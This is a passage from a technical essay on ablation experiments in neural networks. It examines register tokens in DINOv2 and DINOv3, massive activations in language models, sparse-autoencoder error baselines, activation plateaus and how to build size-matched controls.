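| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 64.3% | 57.8% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| Mean | 67.0% | 62.1% | 68.8% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% | 71.5% | 78.6% |
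| Other images' registers | 67.8% | 62.0% | 68.5% | 78.6% | 71.2% | 78.6% |

Only zeroing changed any score by more than 0.6 points. The result was similar in the larger models, where zeroing lowered classification accuracy from 74.5% to 55.2% in DINOv2 and from 73.3% to 36.8% in DINOv3. The other replacements kept scores within 0.8 points of the intact models' scores on all three tasks.

Parodi and colleagues did not report retrieval results for the three alternatives, but that task is too easy to tell us much. DINOv2 with registers found the right picture more than 99% of the time, and even zeroing its registers lowered that rate by only 0.6 points.

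Shuffling is the strictest of the three tests of content because it replaces a register's information about the picture with information about a different picture, whereas substituting the mean only removes it. If the model relied on registers for information about the picture, shuffling should have caused errors.

The registers do hold such information. In an earlier blog post, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, Parodi reported that a linear classifier could identify an image's class from a single DINOv3 register 50.1% of the time. For three of DINOv2's four registers, the figure was 61–64%. The post called registers "load-bearing" and advised engineers to extract them as features. It also reported that replacing registers with their means preserved classification accuracy. Parodi concluded that the model needs registers as targets for attention rather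 than as stores of information. The later tests with noise and shuffling support that conclusion. They also show that if a classifier can read information from a component, this is poor evidence that the network needs the information there.

### What a zero vector becomes

A register can affect other tokens only through attention, and each attention layer first normalises the register's vector. The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For a vector of zeros, the result is

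$$\mathrm{LN}(0) = \gamma \odot 0 + \beta = \beta$$

All four registers therefore enter attention as the same vector, the layer's learned offset $\beta$. Ignoring any bias terms, their keys and values are $W_K\beta$ and $W_V\beta$ for every picture, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the layer's key and value matrices. During training, the layer only added $\beta$ to the normalised vectors of real tokens, so attention never received $\beta$ alone.

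Zeroed registers still take part in attention, but with an unfamiliar key. In the last layer of DINOv3, the summary token normally gives the registers 29.1% of its attention. If the new key attracted as much attention as an average token outside the registers, the registers' share would fall to about 4/201, or 2%, and the weight on every other token would rise by 38%. If the new key scored higher than the natural ones, the registers would take more than 29.1% and pass on a value vector that later layers have never processed. In either case, the patches and the summary token receive the wrong mixture, and the next block starts from altered vectors.

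The measurements fit this account. Attention was unchanged in the first layer, where the registers were still intact. The divergence then grew from layer to layer, reaching 0.18 in DINOv3's last layer. In DINOv2, it reached 0.144 with zeros as replacements and 0.005 with means. If 29.1% of a head's attention goes to the registers, losing that share would produce a divergence of only 0.11. The higher figure for DINOv3 suggests that attention among the remaining tokens also changed, although large differences between heads could also explain it.

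Layer normalisation makes zero a special case because a zero vector has no direction to rescale. If a researcher instead shrank each register to one hundredth of its natural value, the register would move 99% as far as zeroing moves it, but normalisation would restore the original scale and the keys and values would stay almost the same. Distance in the residual stream therefore can't explain the damage by itself. If the size of the change is the cause, it should be measured after normalisation.

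Replacing a register with its mean also makes its key and value constant, but keeps them close to the ones the network learned to work with.

The blog post also reported the effect of zeroing one register at a time. In DINOv3, the four separate losses add up to 7.0 points, compared with 36.6 points when all four registers are zeroed together. In DINOv2, one register receives 16.1% of the summary token's attention and all four together receive 17.9%, yet zeroing that register alone causes a loss of only 4.9 points, compared with 18.9 for all four. Parodi took this as a sign that the registers work as a coordinated system. A simpler possibility is that attention shifts to the intact registers, which can supply a similar constant.

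### The same contrast in language models

Sun, Chen and colleagues had found the same difference between zeros and means two years earlier, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They use "activation" for a single number rather than a vector. In Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B, up to four numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than is typical. These large numbers always occur in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

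When Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero in one layer, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, became infinite on all three text collections they tried. Average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the numbers to their averages instead, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

The mechanism resembles the one for registers. In later layers, most attention goes to the tokens that hold the massive activations, and those tokens add nearly the same vector to every other token, so the attention works as a way to add a constant. Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head, which could add such a constant directly. That model did not develop massive activations.

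They then replaced every register at every layer with its mean in all four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, and ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Parodi and colleagues' central result for DINOv2 classification was therefore already known in 2024, although they do not cite the earlier work. Their study adds DINOv3, tasks that depend on patches, tests with noise and shuffling, and a direct comparison with zeros.

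Sun and colleagues concluded that registers act as fixed biases and do not gather information about the image. The second half of that conclusion goes too far, since classifiers can read an image's class from individual registers. The experiments show only that the model can do the tested tasks without the image information in its registers.

In the language-model data, the two interventions also differ greatly in size. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B had an average value of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Setting it to zero moves it about 18 times as far as setting it to its mean typically does. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of ordinary entries and found no loss. But ordinary entries are around 0.2 in size, so zeroing them hardly changes the vector.

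### Size or implausibility

Parodi and colleagues attribute the damage to zeros being implausible values, far from any natural register. The size of the disturbance is another possible cause. They compared each patch's final features with those of the intact model, found cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.999, and took this as evidence that their replacements "genuinely perturb" the network.

Those cosines are easier to judge when converted to the length of the perturbation relative to the original features. The conversion depends on how the length of the feature vector changes. If the perturbation is perpendicular to the original features, its relative length is $\tan\theta$, which gives 1.3 to 1.4 for zeroing. If the features keep their length, the perturbation's relative length is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$, or about 0.9 for zeroing. The second figure is probably closer, because the features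 come out of a final layer normalisation. For cosines near 1, the two assumptions give almost the same answer.

| Registers replaced by | Cosine, DINOv2 | Relative length, DINOv2 | Cosine, DINOv3 | Relative length, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.605 | 0.9–1.3 | 0.584 | 0.9–1.4 |
| Mean | 0.959 | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| Matched noise | 0.955 | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| Other images' registers | 0.952 | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.06 |

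In DINOv2, the replacements moved the patch features by about 30% of their length without harming any task, so the tasks can tolerate a moderate disturbance. In DINOv3, the replacements moved the features by only about 5%, so the claim that they were "genuinely perturbed" is weak for this model. The segmentation classifier received almost the same features as before, so its score could hardly have changed.

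The small change in DINOv3's patches supports the conclusion about content. If the patches drew much information about the image from the registers, losing it at every layer should have changed them more. Cosine similarity can stay high despite such a change when all patches share a large constant component, but the unchanged scores suggest that nothing important was lost.

The experiment can't separate implausibility from size, because all three replacements are plausible and disturbed the patches far less than zeros did. The study didn't test a plausible replacement with a relative length near 0.9 or an implausible one near 0.3. These lengths also describe the patches at the end of the network, so they partly reflect the damage itself.

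A fairer comparison would use the change at the registers, which Parodi and colleagues do not report. If registers vary so much between images that their total variance, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, exceeds the squared length of their mean, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, then matched noise and shuffling both moved them further than zeroing did, and distance in the residual stream could not explain why zeroing was harmful. If registers are nearly constant, zeroing moved them much further than noise or shuffling did. Sun and colleagues' results make the second case more likely, because in the largest DINOv2 model the massive activations sit in a single register. Measuring $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would show which case holds for the models in the register study, and would take little work because Parodi and colleagues already computed the means and variances for their noise.

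Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random patches as a control, which lowered performance by at most 2.3 points even in the larger models. This control matches the number of tokens zeroed but not the size of the disturbance. In DINOv3's last layer, each register receives 7.3% of the summary token's attention on average, while an average patch receives at most 0.36%, so zeroing four patches affects a much smaller share of the attention than zeroing four registers. The control shows that registers are unusually sensitive to zeroing, but this could be due to either the lost content or the size of the disturbance. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a control with as large a disturbance as zeroing the registers. Separating the two causes would require varying the size and plausibility of disturbances independently.

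### The summary token as a comparison

When Parodi and colleagues also replaced the summary token, with either zeros or the mean, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing. They conclude that the summary token's content is specific to the image and that only registers tolerate replacement.

The result follows from the design of the experiment. The hooks replaced the summary token after every block, including the last, and the classifier reads the summary token from the last block's output. The classifier therefore received the same vector for every picture and gave the same answer, which is right for one class in a thousand. Any token would fail this test if it were the only one the classifier read, and the registers passed because the classifier never reads them. A fairer test would replace the summary token after every block except the last.

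Tasks that use the patches are more informative. In the original DINOv2, zeroing the summary token lowered segmentation from 70.8% to 33.7% and correspondence from 72.0% to 56.1%. Both models with registers lost less than one point on these tasks. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers "buffer" the patches, meaning that the patches no longer depend on the summary token.

The 37.1-point loss behind this conclusion comes from zeroing, the method that the rest of the paper warns against. Parodi and colleagues report mean replacement of the summary token only for classification. According to the blog post, patches in the original DINOv2 give the summary token 20–36% of their attention. The token may therefore serve the same function as registers in the later models, and zeroing it would disturb attention in the same way. If replacing it with its mean preserved segmentation, the patches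 would need a constant target for attention rather than the summary of the picture. The difference between the models would remain, but it would show only that the later models use registers as that target instead.

### What the scores cover

Parodi and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new classifier for each replacement or reused the one trained on the intact model. If they reused it, part of the loss from zeroing could come from features that had moved but still contained the answer. If they trained new ones, 25.4% would mean that zeroing had made the class hard for any linear classifier to recover. New classifiers would also make the test of the other replacements more lenient, because they could adapt to a constant shift in the features. Correspondence compares features directly, so this uncertainty does not affect it. Zeroing lowered DINOv3's correspondence score by 21.1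 points.

They also found that classification became sensitive to zeroed registers only in the last two layers, although attention to registers had built up from the middle of the network. They suggest that the model comes to depend on registers late. But classifiers trained on earlier layers did little better than chance even with the registers intact, so zeroing the registers could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

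Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to frozen features, the outputs of a model whose weights stay fixed. Registers might carry content that matters when engineers fine-tune the model, adapt it from a few examples, or use it to generate images. Replacing the registers in every layer could also hide effects specific to one layer. Comparisons between the models are correlational, because DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in patch size, position encoding and training, as well as in how strongly zeroing the registers affects it.

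## Why perturbations of equal size do unequal damage

Two perturbations of the same length can have very different effects, even when neither removes anything the network uses. A researcher could test whether zeroing the registers did harm because of its size by moving them the same distance in a random direction. If the random move did much less damage, that would not by itself show that the difference came from lost content.

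### Random directions in many dimensions

Let $L(h)$ be the loss on one input when the activation is $h$. For a small perturbation, the change in loss is approximately

$$L(h+\Delta) - L(h) \approx g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

The gradient $g$ points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The matrix of second derivatives, $H$, describes the curvature, or how the gradient changes as the activation changes.

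Suppose $\Delta$ has length $s$ and a random direction in $d$ dimensions. The first term has mean zero, because $\Delta$ is as likely to point against the gradient as along it, and standard deviation $s\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d$. The second term has mean $s^2\operatorname{tr}H/(2d)$, where $\operatorname{tr}H/d$ is the average curvature over all directions.

A perturbation of the same length that points along the gradient has a first-order effect of $s\lVert g\rVert$. In 400 dimensions, about as many as in the smaller DINOv3, a random direction typically has a twentieth of that effect, and fewer than one random direction in 10,000 has even a fifth of it. An ablation can therefore have a larger effect than a random control even if it points far from the gradient. At 81° to the gradient, which is almost perpendicular, its first-order effect is three times that of a typical random direction.

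Averaging over many inputs further reduces the measured damage from random perturbations, because their first-order effects cancel and only the curvature term remains. The first-order effects of an ablation need not cancel, since the removed activation may lower the loss on most inputs.

If a researcher measures damage by KL divergence from the intact model's output, the first-order term is zero for every perturbation. The divergence is zero at the original activation and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero. All the damage from small perturbations then comes from the curvature term, which is the same for $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$.

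### The autoencoder error puzzle

A random perturbation of the same size can be a misleading control. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation is never exact. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with their reconstructions and, for comparison, with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer, as measured by KL divergence.

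Gurnee ruled out several explanations. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals, but rescaling the originals to the reconstructions' length had almost no effect. The damage also didn't depend on errors at different tokens reinforcing one another, since the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage when he replaced the activation at only one token. The gap was smaller for autoencoders trained on attention outputs, with ratios of 0.9 to 1.7.

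He also suggested that random vectors might be a bad baseline. If activations in a 1,000-dimensional space varied along only 500 dimensions, and the model were mostly insensitive to the rest, a random perturbation would have half its squared length in directions that barely matter. By the second-order formula, it would do half the damage of an equally large perturbation confined to the 500 dimensions that activations use. For this to explain ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 by itself, GPT-2 small would have to respond to only 22–45% of its 768 dimensions, or roughly 170 to 350.

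A commenter on the post proposed that the model filters out small errors. Random noise would change every feature slightly, so the filter would remove it, whereas reconstruction errors would change a few features enough to get through. Gurnee replied that reconstructions would then consistently be among the most damaging vectors at their distance. When he compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, some did far more damage than the random vectors, but many did about as much as the average random vector.

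### Directions that resemble natural variation

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, returned to the puzzle with more realistic baselines. An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. They compared it with four others:

- Covariance-matched mixture: the difference between two artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of natural ones.
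- Real mixture: the difference between two natural activations from other inputs.
- Covariance-matched difference: the direction from the original activation to an artificial one.
- Real difference: the direction from the original activation to a natural one.

Both mixtures changed the output much more than isotropic noise of the same length, and their effects were similar. In layer 6, the reconstructions of several autoencoders did about as much damage as the covariance-matched mixture, so the gap Gurnee had found there came mostly from his baseline. In other layers, the reconstruction sometimes did more damage than the matched mixture and sometimes less, according to the forum version of *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (2024). Lee and Heimersheim did not explain this variation.

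The reconstruction error depends systematically on what the activation contains, even when it does the same damage as noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. KL divergence is poorly suited to detecting this dependence because small perturbations with opposite signs produce almost the same divergence.

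A large perturbation can also do unusually little damage. End-to-end autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's output rather than the activation they replace. Their reconstruction errors hardly affected GPT-2's predictions up to a length of about 50, compared with an average distance of 82 between two natural activations in that layer. Beyond 50, the damage rose steeply. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these autoencoders put their errors in directions the model rarely uses.

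For ablation, the most useful comparison is between the real difference and the real mixture. If the original activation is $\mu + \delta$, the real difference points along $\delta' - \delta$, so it removes some of what the activation contains and adds something else. The real mixture points along $\delta_1 - \delta_2$ and removes nothing specific to the current input. Lee and Heimersheim found that the real difference did more damage than the real mixture at equal length, as we would expect if the model were using the activation's content.

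One would also expect this result from geometry. If two perpendicular activations both have length 10, moving the first by 10 units at right angles to itself turns it by 45°. Moving it 10 units towards the second also shortens it, so it turns by 67.5°. Layer normalisation then restores the scale but keeps the larger change in direction. Natural activations share a constant part, which would reduce this geometric effect, but Lee and Heimersheim's comparison doesn't separate the effect from lost content.

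*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which a longer perturbation did less damage. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations towards a concept, such as positive sentiment, in seven language models. At high strengths, letting the activations grow longer lowered perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8, with little change in the effect on the concept. At the highest strength, 20% growth gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. If the activation starts perpendicular to the concept's direction, this growth raises the relative length of the perturbation from 0.76 to 0.85.

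Reversing a perturbation removes the need to find a comparable direction. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), compared deleting an autoencoder feature from an activation with doubling it. The two perturbations have equal length and opposite directions, so the curvature term is the same and the losses differ by $2g\cdot\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the deletion. If the first-order effect of deletion is 2 and the curvature term is 3, deleting the feature raises the loss by 5 and doubling it raises the loss by 1. Lindsey found that deletion did far more damage. So, at least in a small four-layer model, the features' normal values were better for prediction than lower ones, and the result was not due only to fragility along those directions. This argument holds only if the perturbations are small enough for the expansion to hold.

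### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in their *Interim research report*, rotated natural activations in an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, then changed sharply. A rotation of 40° moves an activation by 68% of its length. Heimersheim and Mendel call the region of low response an activation plateau. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones had no plateau.

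Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing stable regions* that plateaus are much larger than the regions in which a network's feed-forward layers behave exactly linearly. Unlike those smaller regions, plateaus also seem to correspond to differences in meaning.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) examined where plateaus come from. They gave GPT-2 Large pairs of texts that differed only in the last token, then moved the activation at that token gradually from one version to the other. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed close to the output for the first text, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the output for the second. The switch became more abrupt with every layer between the edit and the measurement. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward layers constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention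 outputs constant made little difference. Plateaus also occurred in a version of the model without layer normalisation, so normalisation can't fully explain them.

At the edge of a plateau, the feed-forward layers become much more sensitive to small changes in their input. The gradient and curvature at the original activation contain little information about this edge, so the second-order expansion can predict almost no damage even when the perturbation ruins the output.

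The distance to the edge depends on direction. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved 1,000 activations in small steps towards other natural activations and towards covariance-matched artificial ones. The response rose most steeply after an average distance of 20.6 towards natural activations and 26.2 towards artificial ones. A perturbation of length 23 would therefore typically cross the edge if it pointed towards a natural activation, but not if it pointed towards an artificial one. Heimersheim had reported a similar difference, but he became less confident in it after his work with Lee showed that it nearly vanished when the directions no longer involved removing the original activation. Giglemiani and colleagues' directions did involve removing it, so the same doubt applies to their result.

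A control must therefore match the ablation's length on each input, since matching only the average can fail. Suppose the edge is 20 units away on every input, and an ablation moves half of the activations by 5 units and the other half by 25. The ablation ruins half the outputs, but a control that moves every activation by 15 units, the same average distance, does almost no damage.

Plateaus could also explain why perturbations do more damage together than separately. For example, zeroing all four of DINOv3's registers at once did far more damage than the sum of the damage from zeroing each one alone. Each single change may have been small enough to stay within a plateau, while the combined change was not. This is speculative, because the experiments on plateaus used language models and DINOv3 is a vision model.

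### Evidence for error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel had looked for plateaus because of the theory of superposition, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If so, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, and each active feature produces small false readings of others. To compute reliably, the network must suppress these readings without suppressing real features.

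A threshold in later layers would make perturbations of equal size do unequal damage. Suppose those layers measure each feature by the activation's component along its direction, and changes smaller than 3 have no effect. In 400 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 10 typically changes each measurement by about 10/√400 = 0.5, so it has no effect. A perturbation of length 10 along one feature's direction changes that feature's measurement by 10, which is well above the threshold.

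Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether networks treat feature directions in this way. They rotated an activation $a$ towards a direction while keeping its length:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\,\lVert a\rVert\, u$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $a$. They made the change at the last token in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation moved in the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the median response over 30 short texts crossed a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions.

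The candidate feature directions were of three kinds. Contrastive directions are differences between the average activations of two sets of matched prompts, such as sentences about "he" and "she". A second set came from a sparse autoencoder, and a third from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were isotropic random directions, the main directions of natural variation (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and random differences, each of which is the average of the differences within 30 random pairs of natural activations. Random differences are the strictest control because they are built the same way as contrastive directions, except that the pairs have no concept in common.

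Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, each divided by the amount needed when that direction acts alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted

$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, the two directions combine like the perpendicular sides of a right-angled triangle, and a mixture reaches the threshold as easily as either direction alone. With a higher $p$, a mixed perturbation must be longer to reach the threshold, by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$ when the two directions are equally sensitive and mixed in equal parts. The last column of the table gives this extra length.

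| Directions | Mean exponent $p$ | 95% interval | Extra length for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The candidate directions differ from the controls as the theory predicts, though the effect is small. For contrastive directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and many changes of layer, threshold and measure. It fell towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions towards random ones. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The exponents in real models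 may therefore be low because the candidate directions only approximate the real features.

An exponent of 2 corresponds to a response that depends on a quadratic expression like $\Delta^\top H\Delta$. Such an expression can make some directions far more sensitive than others, but it can't make thousands of feature directions more sensitive than their mixtures in a space with fewer dimensions than features. The exponent measures only this difference between features and mixtures, because each direction's own sensitivity cancels out. The sensitivities varied much more, and KL divergence was up to 70 times as large along the most sensitive directions as along the least sensitive.

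A preliminary experiment on three of the same six models compared sensitivities directly. Contrastive directions for language, programming language and gender changed later layers at much smaller angles than random differences or autoencoder features did. Most autoencoder features behaved like random differences, although their exponent is above 2 in the later study. Both results can hold, because a direction can be only slightly more effective than its mixtures and still need a large perturbation to have an effect. But together they make it doubtful that autoencoder features are the variables the model computes with.

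Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may have another cause. Training might make a network robust around familiar activations without a mechanism for correcting features, or later layers might move slightly unnatural activations back towards the surface where natural activations lie. In preliminary searches for the directions with the highest exponents, they also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

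### Sensitivity and content

An ablation may do more damage than a control of equal length because the network uses the removed content, or because the ablation happens to point in sensitive directions. The second-order expansion shows how much of the difference each control can account for. Mean ablation changes the activation by $-\delta$. If $H$ is the same on every input, the average damage is

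$$-\,\mathbb{E}[g\cdot\delta] + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

The first term is positive when the activation's deviations from its mean lower the loss. The second depends on how closely the directions in which activations vary match those to which the network is sensitive. A perturbation with the same covariance, but drawn independently of the input, has the same second term and no first term. Isotropic noise of equal average squared length also has no first term, and its second term is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma\operatorname{tr}H/(2d)$.

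For example, suppose an activation has 400 dimensions but varies in only 20 of them, equally in each, with a total variance of 1. Suppose also that the loss has a curvature of 10 in those 20 dimensions and zero in the others, and that the first-order benefit of the deviations is 1.

| Perturbation | First-order damage | Curvature damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
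| Covariance-matched noise | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The ablation does 24 times as much damage as isotropic noise, but only 1.2 times as much as covariance-matched noise. Shuffling the perturbation's entries or randomly flipping their signs also preserves its length, but usually not its alignment with natural variation. These controls can therefore have the same weakness as isotropic noise.

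The covariance-matched control has the opposite weakness, because subtracting the damage it does can remove some of the effect the researcher wanted to measure. A network may be sensitive to the directions in which activations vary because it uses the information they carry. Matched noise in those directions supplies false information, so the damage it does partly reflects that use. In the extreme case, a component carries only one number, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and its activations vary along a single line. A control that stays on that line and is the same size as the ablation must be either the ablation itself or its exact reverse.

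A model can also be highly sensitive to a perturbation for reasons unrelated to information about the input. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, for example, work like a constant. A researcher who knew only that zeroing them did more harm than other perturbations of the same size could not tell whether they worked like a constant or carried the answer.

The kind of change in the output can help distinguish a specific effect from general disruption when the size of the change cannot. In the preliminary experiment, the response to the English-to-Mandarin direction in Qwen3-1.7B began at about the angle where the model's text started to change, and at around 20°, about 80% of the tokens it produced were Mandarin. A general disruption would be unlikely to produce text in one particular language.

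## Controls of equal size, and a full test on three vision architectures

Premise 4 is that another disturbance of the same size at the same place would have done less harm. To test it, researchers add a control, a second disturbance that resembles the ablation but does not depend on what the component computed. If the ablation does more harm than the control, the difference must come from some property the two do not share, so the conclusion depends on which properties the control matches.

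### What a control can match

| Property | How a researcher builds the control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Ablate equally many units chosen at random | Losing that many units does the damage, whichever they are |
| Position | Disturb the same layer at the same tokens | The network is fragile there |
| Length | Add a vector as long as $\Delta$ that points elsewhere | Any move of that size does the damage |
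| Magnitude in each channel | Keep the size of every entry of $\Delta$ but change some signs | Large values in normally quiet channels do the damage |
| Covariance | Add the difference between activations from two other inputs, rescaled to the length of $\Delta$ | The network is sensitive wherever activations naturally vary |
| Plausibility | Insert the component's activation from another input | An unnatural activation does the damage |

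One control can match several of these properties, and researchers often use more than one control. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to frightening scenes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. Zeroing the 256 neurons it found lowered the model's recognition rate for frightening pictures by 12.9 percentage points and hardly affected the other three categories. The paper compared this with zeroing random neurons, random neurons spread over the layers in the same proportions, and neurons from the same layers whose average activation was within 10% of the originals'. It also repeated the whole search with shuffled emotion labels, because a search through many thousands of neurons can find a set that looks special by chance. None of the matched sets had much effect.

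Matching each neuron's activation does not ensure that the perturbations have the same length. Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, and the ablation removes the sum of these vectors. If 256 vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 16. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the length is about 82. Neurons chosen because they respond to the same emotion may add similar vectors. Removing them would then move the stream much further than removing random neurons with the same activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that avoids this problem by adding random features until their combined vector is as long as the one the ablation removes.

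### Why the number of units is a weak match

Many studies use controls that match only the number of units ablated. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, studied a model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They gave it 35 colour illusions, each with two regions that have the same colour but look different because of their surroundings. In one layer, 140 of the 512 channels responded differently to the two regions. Zeroing these channels reduced the difference between the regions in a later layer by 43.8%. Zeroing 140 random channels reduced it by an average of 4.7% over 500 sets, with 95% of the sets giving reductions between −21.4% and 28.2%.

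The control shows that zeroing 140 random channels doesn't usually have this effect, but it doesn't rule out that the selected channels mattered more because zeroing them moved the activation further. Zeroing a channel changes it by its own value. If the selected channels had typical values of 2 and the random ones 0.5, the ablation would move the activation by about 24 units and the control by about 6. Ranka and Chopra do not report these distances. They also chose the channels and measured the effect on the same 35 pictures. When they chose the channels on 34 pictures and tested them on the remaining one, the median reduction was 21.8%, which is within the range for the random sets, although the two figures are calculated differently.

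A control can also differ from the ablated group in its number of channels. In another test, Ranka and Chopra measured how much the generated picture changed when they zeroed channels in the later layer. At the two noise levels they relied on, zeroing one subset of the illusion channels changed the picture 57–61% less than zeroing random channels did, which they took as a sign that this subset has little influence on the output. But they list only one random control for each noise level, alongside groups of different sizes, so it cannot match them all in size. In the earlier layer, the corresponding subset had 56 of the 140 channels. If the control had 140 channels and the squared error grew in proportion to the number zeroed, zeroing 56 would change the picture 60% less regardless of what those channels did.

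Random units may also come from parts of the network that are more sensitive to ablation. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that perplexity in a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, was about 66 times higher after removing random layers than after removing the same number of attention layers. This figure is an average over five random draws, some of which included critical early layers. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a similar problem with neurons. A few random sets contained neurons that the model depended on heavily, and the spread of the damage kept growing as the researchers drew more sets, so they could not use it as a stable unit for measuring an effect.

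### Getting the length right

A control has to match the ablation in length where the intervention acts. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) zeroed language-model features that predicted brain activity, and chose control features that were active about as often and as strongly. It matched these statistics on activations averaged over time, but at single tokens, where it zeroed the features, the control features carried less activation.

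A control perturbation of equal length can still be a poor comparison if the channel it disturbs was much smaller to begin with. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) follows the very large entries of the residual stream while a small language model trains. When the researchers disturbed one of these entries, the model pulled it back more strongly than it pulled back a random channel disturbed by the same length. This suggested a mechanism specific to massive activations, but the random channel had started out small. When they rescaled the 16 largest channels together, with the same effect on the activation's overall size, the pull was similar.

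Some researchers divide the damage by the length of the perturbation instead of building a matched control, which can reverse a result. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), ablating rarely active features of a sparse autoencoder did about 32% less damage than ablating features of an untrained one, but 69% more damage per unit of length. Dividing by length only partly corrects for size when damage is measured by KL divergence, which grows with the square of the length for small perturbations. Doubling the length then quadruples the damage, so the damage per unit of length still doubles.

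### Crossing size with plausibility

Equal length separates lost content from size, but an ablation may also do harm because the new activation is unnatural. A researcher can separate size from implausibility by varying them independently, which takes four replacements. The earlier circle of natural activations with radius 10 gives an example. The current activation is (10, 0):

| | Plausible (on the circle) | Implausible (off the circle) |
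|---|---|---|
| Small, about 1 unit | (9.95, 1) | (11, 0) |
| Large, 20 units | (−10, 0) | (30, 0) |

Damage from the small, plausible replacement suggests that the lost content matters, since neither size nor implausibility can easily explain it. If the large, plausible replacement does more damage than the small one, size matters. If the small, implausible replacement does more damage than the plausible one of the same size, the network is reacting to something unnatural, as it does when an intervention activates one of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe. The large, implausible replacement is hard to interpret alone because both causes are present, but comparing it with the other three shows whether size and implausibility reinforce each other.

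The comparison works only if all four replacements remove the same content. Otherwise, a large replacement may do more damage because it removes more information. For an image model, one could meet this condition by making each replacement independent of the picture.

The register study tested only small, plausible changes and large, implausible ones, filling two of the four cells. To fill the small, implausible cell, a researcher could start from the mean register and add a short fixed vector in a direction in which registers hardly vary. Filling the large, plausible cell requires natural registers as far from the original as zero is. If registers are nearly constant, there are no such registers, so every large change is implausible. Researchers cannot use this kind of experiment on such a component to tell whether a large change does harm because it is large or because it is implausible.

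### The shuffled and sign-flip nulls

A recent preprint by Kousar and Zia reports the most complete test of premise 4 in vision models, using controls they call size-matched nulls. They tested three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B) and two networks that use attention but no Mamba. DeiT-Small keeps the same grid of tokens throughout. Swin-T progressively merges tokens, as MambaVision does, and restricts attention to windows of the image.

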